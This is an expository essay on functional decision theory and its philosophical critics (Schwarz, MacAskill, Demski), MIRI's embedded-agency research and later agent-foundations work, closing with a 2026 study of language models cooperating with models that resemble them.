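Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, refereed the paper for a philosophy journal. He recounts in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he recommended letting the authors resubmit after major revisions. The editors rejected the paper, which had already been through one round of revision. Schwarz thought FDT's advice about blackmail "insane", but said that this was no reason to reject a paper. He objected that the presentation was unclear, that the criticisms of CDT and EDT were mostly old or mistaken, and that the authors had overlooked similar theories by David Gauthier and Justin Fisher.

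A second paper, Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), did better, introducing FDT to readers of *The Journal of Philosophy*. It uses problems in which Death has predicted where the agent will be tomorrow and will go there to collect the agent. In one, a CDT agent that values its life at $1,000 refuses to pay $1 for a truly random coin that would give it an even chance of escaping.

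Their more general case against CDT adds a third destination, Mount Olympus. The climb costs $1,001, but anyone who dies there gets to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501. The net payoffs are:

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent in Aleppo** | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Agent in Damascus** | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| **Agent on Olympus** | −1 | −1 | 500 |

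Wherever Death is, the agent would do better in one of the two cities than on Olympus, so CDT rules out the climb. But Death predicts perfectly, so going to a city yields 0 and climbing yields 500. FDT and EDT agents both climb. Levinstein and Soares use XOR Blackmail, where the FDT agent refuses to pay, to separate FDT from EDT.

They acknowledge that FDT still needs a theory of logical counterfactuals and a measure of how similar two algorithms are. The paper was published despite this gap, but it doesn't seem to have persuaded the profession. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) claims that no academic decision theorist accepts FDT, not even Levinstein. A commenter on LessWrong objects that this leaves out philosophers working in industry, some of whom accept it.

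### Keeping score

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly by claiming that FDT agents get more utility. Schwarz replies that this depends on how one compares the agents. Among agents already facing a blackmailer, for example, those who pay do better. FDT agents do better only if the comparison also reflects how often each kind of agent gets into each situation. Schwarz grants that an engineer designing an agent might want to compare them that way. But a causal theorist can deny that Newcomb's problem is "fair", because the outcome also depends on what is in the box, which the agent cannot control.

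The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar complaint in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher who had commented on a draft, gave the fullest answer. He conceded that the FDT paper "dropped the ball" on fairness and proposed UDT's standard, which scores a choice by its average result under the probabilities that define the problem, before the agent observes anything. This works for any problem that can be drawn as a game tree with a single player and chance events, where unfair problems cannot arise. Demski acknowledged that it does not cover logical uncertainty or games with several players.

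He also said that FDT was meant as an umbrella term for MIRI's decision theories, and that its vagueness was partly deliberate. That is reasonable for a research programme, but it fits badly with a paper that presents FDT as "one elegant criterion" and reports that it outperforms its rivals. Writers outside MIRI also make such claims loosely. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) criticizes writers on the subject for often saying that one theory outperforms another without defining what performing well means.

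### Choosing the box with the bomb

MacAskill's best-known objection is a case called Bomb. The last person alive must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a bomb that will burn them to death if they take it. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the person and put a bomb in Left only if she predicted they would take Right. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion predictions, and she left a note saying that she predicted Right.

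FDT recommends Left because, if the person's decision function had output Left, the simulation would almost certainly have output Left too, and there would be no bomb. MacAskill argues that this violates a basic constraint on any decision theory, which is that someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the better one.

Demski compares the complaint to that of a gambler who takes a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour, loses, and then calls the bet irrational. Before the prediction, a policy of taking Left saves $100 at a 10⁻²⁴ risk of burning to death. FDT therefore recommends Left only to someone who would accept that risk to save $100, which means valuing the avoidance of such a death at less than $10²⁶. If the predictor made mistakes more often, FDT would soon recommend Right. Mechanical Blackmail has a similar cut-off. With $1,000 to pay and $1,000,000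 at stake, an FDT agent refuses if the blackmailer wrongly targets refusers 0.09% of the time and pays if she does so 0.11% of the time. (The paper gives the second figure as 0.011%, which is below the 0.1% threshold and must be a slip.)

This shows Left is the better policy, but MacAskill objects to the act of choosing Left once the bomb is in view. Demski's answer persuades only someone who already thinks the earlier probabilities still matter. Counterfactual Mugging divides people in the same way.

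Another commenter on MacAskill's post pointed out that the case doesn't specify what the simulated person saw. If the simulation saw no bomb, a person who sees one has a different input and can follow the policy "Left if there is no bomb, Right if there is", which UDT also recommends. If the simulation saw a bomb, the person cannot tell whether they are the simulation. A purely selfish person would take Right, which saves their life if they are real and makes no difference to them if they are a simulation about to end. UDT can't express this kind of selfishness, because it assigns value to whole histories of the world without marking which person is "me". The commenter thought this was a problem for a theory of human decisions, but not for the design of AI.

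Bentham's Bulldog offers a variant that Demski's point about rarity does not answer. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time wakes people from a deep sleep only if she predicts that, thirty years later, they will painfully cut off a leg for no benefit. FDT tells those she wakes to cut off the leg, so almost every FDT agent who wakes up will lose one. But this is Parfit's hitchhiker with a leg in place of the $1,000. Anyone who rejects FDT's answer because the benefit has already arrived should also refuse to pay the driver.

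### Supposing that mathematics is different

Schwarz's technical objection is harder to answer. Suppose an agent's decision function outputs A on some input, and the agent considers what would happen if the function output B instead. The agent presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, because otherwise it couldn't calculate anything. But those axioms entail that the function outputs A. The agent would then be certain of the axioms and also certain that something they entail is false, which no probability function allows.

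Yudkowsky and Soares claim support for FDT from a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce. Under the theorem, an agent whose preferences and beliefs meet certain conditions will act as if it maximises expected utility. They argue that the theorem covers FDT because Joyce leaves open how an agent should imagine the results of its options. Schwarz replies that Joyce does require a supposition to leave the agent's probabilities coherent, and requires an act to be true on the supposition used to evaluate it. He argues that FDT can violate the second requirement, because an FDT agent that supposes its function refuses to pay a blackmailer concludes that there would probably be no blackmail, and so no refusal.

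The probabilities in the FDT paper's worked examples remain coherent only because each model has a few variables and omits how the function's output follows from arithmetic. An agent that knew how its own function worked would face Schwarz's problem. Demski points to logical induction, a MIRI method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements without being certain of everything one's beliefs entail. He admits that it had so far produced only something closer to EDT. His reply makes it plausible that an agent could reason sensibly about its function's output, but it doesn't restore the use of Joyce's theorem.

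Schwarz asks why FDT needs an impossible supposition. An agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses B in this problem, which is possible because such agents exist. He also asks whether changing the function's output in one problem leaves its outputs in other problems fixed. If it doesn't, FDT may recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

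Defenders of FDT answer that CDT has the same problem, because in a deterministic world causal theorists also have to imagine an agent doing what it cannot do. Schwarz denies this, saying that when causal theorists imagine someone taking one box, they also imagine that person's decision function outputting "one box". This is a fair reply about ordinary cases, though causal theorists would still have to specify what else differs in the imagined world to give a full account of CDT.

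### Which algorithm is it running?

Even with a good theory of such suppositions, an FDT agent would need to know which parts of the world run its algorithm. MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when a familiar one does not. The two machines compute different functions if the foreign sign means "negative", but the same function if it means "positive", and their physical workings don't determine which it means. And if a system runs a computation whenever some suitable mapping links its physical states to the computation's steps, part of the US economy might happen to run an agent's decision function. The agent would then have to imagine the economy changing with its choice.

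Demski agrees that this is one of the main obstacles to a satisfying account. He argues that other theories need such facts too, for instance to determine which physical systems can suffer, if suffering is a matter of computation. His argument gives people who hold that view of the mind a reason to look for an answer, but it doesn't provide one.

One of the 2026 replies on LessWrong proposes a test that avoids the word "same". An agent assumes that its own code outputs "one box" and checks whether it can now infer more about what the predictor did. The result doesn't change if the prediction is written in another language or with the signs reversed, so the test handles the foreign calculator. But it resembles the proof search of 2015, and an agent that can prove what it will do could again infer anything from a false assumption about its output.

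A predictor may also not model the agent's reasoning at all. Levinstein and Soares describe one who looks only at eye colour, knowing that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this also takes both boxes. MacAskill, whose version uses nationality, argues that most realistic ways of predicting people are like this, so FDT would usually recommend taking both boxes, even though the appeal of taking one motivated the theory. Demski is willing to accept that answer in some of these cases. In others he suspects a partial connection between the agent's choice and other people's. For example, if one Scot in ten takes both boxes because of a fairy tale they read as a child, a Scot who read it and imagines choosing differently should imagine those others choosing differently too.

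*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) makes a similar point from the perspective of CDT. It defends CDT's answers to Newcomb problems with no fantastic elements, in which the predictor sorts people into categories, and notes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to assume a very different method of prediction.

A defender also cannot just use the probability of the prediction given the agent's own output. Bentham's Bulldog points out that this would turn FDT into a version of EDT that ignores the agent's observations, and would bring back the smoking lesion problem. FDT needs a measure of dependence stricter than correlation and looser than exact copying, and its defenders have not produced one.

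### A promise instead of a theory of rationality

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) defends FDT's advice by giving up the claim that following it is always rational. Everyone agrees that an agent can benefit from committing in advance, for example to refusing a blackmailer. The paper argues that an agent should therefore commit now, once and for all, to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Such an agent will pay Parfit's driver and, in a cleaned-up version of Bomb, take the Left box, while admitting that the act does it no good at that moment.

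MacAskill had suggested something similar within CDT, whose proponents can judge dispositions separately from acts. On either view, much of the dispute with philosophers is about what "rational" means. This also brings FDT back to Soares and Fallenstein's original question of which program someone should write.

Such a commitment cannot affect predictions based on an older version of the agent, just as a CDT agent cannot affect them by rewriting itself. The post dismisses this worry for humans because nobody has been predicting them in enough detail. The worry is more serious for software, as in Retro Blackmail. The post also treats counterfactuals as a separate, unanswered question. An agent deciding what to commit to has to know how a similar but not identical agent would respond.

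## Decision theory within embedded agency, and what followed, 2018 to 2026

Nobody had managed to define logical counterfactuals, and by 2018 two MIRI researchers, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, saw that failure as part of a larger one. Standard theories of rational choice describe an agent that stands outside the world and acts on it, but a real agent is part of the world and has to reason and choose from inside it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey first posted in 2018, describes the problems that arise when theorists stop assuming that the agent is outside the world.

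### The player and the robot

"Embedded Agency" has two main characters: Alexei, who is playing a video game, and Emmy, a robot who lives in the world she wants to change. Alexei sees the game on a screen, acts through a controller and can hold the entire game in his head. He can treat the game as a function from button presses to results, compare the presses and pick the best. Emmy has no controller and is too small to contain a full model of her world. Her choice is a fact about that world like any other, and she may be able to predict it.

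AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner, is already a mathematical theory of agents like Alexei. The agent in this model considers every program that might be producing its observations and rewards. It gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ, discards the programs that conflict with what it has seen, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so nobody can run it, but Demski and Garrabrant say that it makes them feel they understand Alexei, and they wanted to understand Emmy equally well. AIXI doesn't explain Emmy, because it considers only computable worlds, and none of those can contain an uncomputable agent like AIXI itself.

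They divide Emmy's difficulties into four:

- **Decision theory:** how to choose when no function from actions to results is given.
- **Embedded world-models:** how to form useful beliefs about a world that is bigger than the agent and includes it.
- **Robust delegation:** how to build a more capable successor, or become one, without losing the original goals.
- **Subsystem alignment:** how to stop the agent's own parts from working against it, for instance when a subsystem told to make money pursues money at any cost.

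These problems overlap. A world much bigger than the agent may contain copies of it, which is how Newcomblike problems arise. An agent too small to consider every hypothesis from the start cannot learn in the Bayesian way, by ruling hypotheses out, and agents that learn in other ways tend to conflict with their future selves. So even an agent that never builds a successor has a delegation problem. On this view, a complete decision theory would need answers from the other three areas.

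### Five dollars or ten

The five-and-ten problem shows how an agent's knowledge of itself can ruin a very easy choice. The agent can take $5 or $10 and wants only money. Let A() be the agent's program and U() the world's program, which returns 5 if A() returns 5 and 10 if A() returns 10. The agent knows both programs. It spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form

(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)

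where x and y may be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

This looks safe, but consider the statement P: "If the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets $0."

1. Suppose P has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5, because 5 is more than 0.
2. The first half of P is then true, since the agent takes $5 and gets $5.
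3. The second half is true as well, because the agent does not take the $10, and in formal logic an "if" statement with a false premise counts as true.

So if P has a proof, P is true, and the agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. This is written □(□P → P) → □P, where □ means "it is provable that". A proof of P therefore exists, and an agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the $5.

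The agent has made no logical mistake. It concludes that the $10 is worthless because it will not take the money, and it does not take the money because of that conclusion. Thinking for longer doesn't help, since only an agent that stops searching early takes the $10 by default.

The rule here is lopsided because the agent takes the $5 whenever it finds a suitable proof. Demski and Garrabrant also describe an agent that looks for short proofs first and takes whichever action they show to be better. It takes the $10, since the genuine proof is very short. But if someone rewrites the world's program in a more roundabout way, the genuine proof gets longer while the misleading ones barely do, and the agent finds a misleading one first. The 2015 version of UDT looks for the best outcome first, which avoids this problem, but only when there are proofs to find.

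### Trying the other action now and then

Making the agent slightly uncertain of its own action, the fix already suggested for EDT, often helps little here. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still reason the same way about that 95% case. If the uncertainty comes from cosmic rays, the agent will still expect the unlikely action to turn out badly.

A better remedy from machine learning is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes each action with at least some small probability. An agent that played the five-and-ten game many times would eventually take the $10 and learn what it is worth. The agent must not know when it is about to explore, or it could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing about ordinary ones. One way to ensure this is to make the agent take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of its next one, which is a probabilistic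 version of "playing chicken with the universe".

In some cases, an agent still learns the wrong lesson from exploration. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who is a superb judge of character or has read the agent's source code. A random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer could not have predicted it or sees no point in punishing a one-off. The agent would learn that it gains by stealing, but if it stole as a policy, the interviewer would not hire it. In Newcomblike problems generally, other people respond to what the agent is disposed to do, and a random act reveals little about that.

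People have no trouble taking the $10. A person who knows they will take it may have odd ideas about the alternative, such as that they would have to be blind to take the $5, but can still see that $5 is less. Someone describing the problem from outside can also find the answer easily, by putting in one agent after another and comparing the results. But that person has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, which Demski and Garrabrant consider most of the work of solving the problem.

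### Alice's card

UDT handles some cases in which exploration fails. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a card game. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then gives his probability *p* that the card is high. Alice loses *p*² dollars, so she wants Bob to think the card is low. Bob loses *p*² if the card is low and (1 − *p*)² if it is high, so he does best by giving his honest opinion. He can't see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she thinks.

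Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, Bob gives *p* = 0 and she loses nothing, which is the best possible result. But if Alice is someone who shows low cards, Bob will take a hidden card as proof that it is high. Her expected losses before the draw are:

- Show a low card, hide a high one: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $1 = $0.50
- Hide either card: Bob always gives *p* = 0.5, so she loses 0.5² = $0.25

A UDT agent in Alice's place hides the low card. That costs it 25 cents, but the same policy would have saved it 75 cents if the card had been high. An agent that chooses the best action after seeing its card cannot keep the card secret from Bob. The game has the same structure as Counterfactual Mugging, but it only requires an opponent who understands Alice well. Many people would also recognise her reason for keeping quiet.

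The calculation is easy because Alice knows in advance that there are two cards and two things she can do with each. UDT acts on the plan that its earlier self would have chosen, so the earlier self must have foreseen every situation. This is possible with a Bayesian prior that contains every possibility from the start. An embedded agent sometimes has to think of new possibilities, and its earlier self can't have planned for those. UDT also leaves the choice among an enormous number of plans to that earlier self, which knows less and may be less intelligent.

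### Betting on theorems

Soares and Fallenstein had put their hopes in a theory of logical uncertainty. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues published *Logical Induction*, MIRI's main result on the subject.

Bayesian theory assumes that an agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can meet that standard for a rich enough mathematical theory. A program could start with inconsistent probabilities and correct them after each new proof, but its beliefs may then swing back and forth forever, because none of its initial hypotheses is correct.

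A common test of rational belief is that nobody should be able to sell the believer a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. A reasoner with limited computing power fails this test against anyone who has proved more theorems. Logical induction weakens the test to cover only betting strategies that can be computed fairly quickly. Roughly, no such strategy should be able to win unlimited amounts from the reasoner while risking only a limited amount.

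An agent can use this method to assign sensible probabilities to a program's possible outputs before running it. Nate Soares, in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), called it "an interesting hint" about probabilistic reasoning in mathematics but not a full answer. When used for decisions, the method removes EDT's division by zero, but it does not guarantee that an agent will have reasonable expectations about actions it thinks it is unlikely to take.

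It also leaves open which mathematical facts an updateless agent should ignore. To demand more than $1 against the human who writes 9, UDT would have had to choose its policy as if it had not yet deduced that number. Demski and Garrabrant list "logical updatelessness" among their open problems. Five years later, in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Wei Dai wrote that he still did not see how to make the most obvious version of the idea work.

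### From a warning to a puzzle

Soares and Fallenstein had argued for their research with stories of programs that lose $100 million to a blackmailer. Demski and Garrabrant's reason was their worry that developers might build very powerful systems while thinking about them with the wrong concepts. They used the five-and-ten problem because it shows that nobody can explain what choosing is, even when the agent knows everything and only has to pick the larger pile of money. They did not expect intelligent machines to run into trouble because they know their own actions, or future systems to cause disasters by being "bad at counterfactuals". They compared their work to science and most other alignment research to engineering.

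MIRI called this aim "deconfusion". Soares gave the example of infinity. At ten he was confused about how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, as the best mathematicians of 1700 had been, but by twenty he had learned the concepts that later mathematicians worked out.

The new justification is easier to defend because it does not require future AI systems to resemble the agents in the puzzles. But it is harder to check, because anyone can see that a program that pays the blackmailer has failed, while it is much harder for an outsider to tell whether AI developers have become less confused.

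### MIRI changes course

In 2017 MIRI started a second line of research alongside agent foundations, its name for the work on decision theory, logical uncertainty and related problems. The new projects involved writing software, and one aim was to find a more transparent alternative to gradient descent, which trains neural networks through repeated small adjustments. MIRI kept most of the details private. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", and that he did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. He was referring to the research begun in 2017, and work on agent foundations continued.

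That work at MIRI ended in 2024. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) said it had put policy and public communication ahead of research, because alignment research was moving too slowly and the public had taken warnings about AI more seriously than expected. Its researchers, polled in autumn 2023, gave a median estimate of nine years until human-level general AI. One staff member disagreed with the new strategy in a note to the update, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best.

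In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month. MIRI parted with the team because Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set it up, no longer expected this kind of work to yield significant results in time. They did not say that anyone had shown the team's questions to be misguided. By December, MIRI (2024) was describing an extinction-level catastrophe as extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend frontier AI research.

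In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) said he would continue working independently. His main programme concerns "tiling", the question of when an agent that can rewrite itself will preserve properties that matter for safety. He thinks the main difficulty is trusting something at least as intelligent as oneself without being able to predict its behaviour in detail. He also thought secrecy had slowed MIRI's research by depriving it of feedback, though some colleagues disagreed.

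In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. A commenter on *What just happened*, a retrospective on AI alignment, praised the plan to solve agent foundations first mainly because it "failed gracefully", unlike spending large amounts of money and computing power on systems nobody understood.

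Dai was more critical of how MIRI had presented the theory. Dai thought MIRI had perhaps "mispositioned" FDT as a clear advance, and that philosophers might have taken more interest if MIRI had said that UDT exposed a set of new problems. Dai was no longer sure that UDT was even on the right track.

One problem on Dai's list is awkward for the argument that agents should follow FDT because its followers end up richer. Suppose that 90% of a large population follow UDT and 10% follow CDT, and no one can tell which theory another agent follows. Random pairs play the prisoner's dilemma once, with the payoffs from the start of this account. A UDT agent reasons that the other UDT agents will do as it does. Cooperating is then worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points and defecting is worth 1, so it cooperates. The CDT agents defect and average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 points. They end up richer than the UDT agents,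 even though the UDT agents would do worse if they all defected.

### Newer theories of embedded agents

MIRI picked out two frameworks as its most interesting public work of 2020, one of which was Garrabrant's Cartesian frames. Cartesian frames treat a boundary between agent and environment as one way among others of dividing up a physical situation. This is relevant to the old complaint that no part of a computer is labelled "the action". In 2021 Garrabrant introduced finite factored sets, a method for inferring which variables come before others in time without using Pearl's causal graphs. Neither Cartesian frames nor finite factored sets include a rule for choosing actions.

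The other was infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, which deals with agents whose hypotheses may not include the true world. In outline, each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst case across that set. The agent can therefore act on a partial description of a world too big for it to model. Researchers are still developing the approach, and LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* index lists a paper on infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory from April 2025.

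Hutter has also studied the embedded version of AIXI. The simplest way to embed AIXI is to let it predict its own actions by the same rules it applies to everything else. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call the result joint AIXI in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Joint AIXI reasons somewhat like an EDT agent, because considering an action makes it favour hypotheses that predicted the action.

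Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that joint AIXI fails. Wyeth and Hutter studied a world in which the reward at each step, 0 or 1, equals the agent's action. They proved that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of this rule, and the probability it gives to the whole run of correct rewards falls to zero. Rescaling its probabilities to add up to 1 fixes the problem for every deterministic environment, though probably not for those that involve chance. The proof of failure assumes an adversary picks the actions. Joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself, so no one yet knows whether it would behave well in practice.

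Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of the reflective oracle, a MIRI idea from 2015. If two agents each try to predict the other by running its program, neither calculation ever ends. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle, and answers at random where a definite answer would cause a contradiction. A version of AIXI with such an oracle can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter call this approach "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated)", partly because a computer could approach the oracle's answers through successively better guesses. The approach still assumes unlimited computing power, which is a serious limitation.

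*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Such an agent can use what it knows about itself to predict similar agents, whereas in FDT someone has to add that similarity to the graph by hand.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* introduces another proposal, "personal decision theory", which stays closer to Pearl. It tells an agent to take the action that, by its own estimate, would give it the most utility. One scores a decision theory by imagining it imposed on a whole population, for example through education. Personal decision theory gets the best possible score under certain assumptions. This standard resembles MIRI's question of which program somebody should write, applied to people.

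### Putting the puzzles to language models

Researchers can now give Newcomblike problems to AI systems that people use. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity to the other player can induce language models to cooperate.

One of the study's measures of similarity uses multiple-choice questions about decision theory. Some are about attitudes, such as whether to cooperate with an exact copy that cannot see one's move. Others test understanding, such as whether Alice should buy and wear a sleep mask before facing transparent boxes. The mask resembles the blindfold that an EDT agent would pay for. Two models' similarity is the proportion of questions they answer the same way. Models answering at random would agree about 34.1% of the time.

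This gives a number for partial similarity, which FDT's defenders have not managed to define. But two models may agree because they learned from the same texts about Newcomb's problem, and such agreement would not show that their choices in a new game depend on the same computation. Cooperation also doesn't show which theory a model follows, because EDT and FDT both recommend cooperating with a close copy, and a model might also cooperate because it learned from human writing that cooperation is good.
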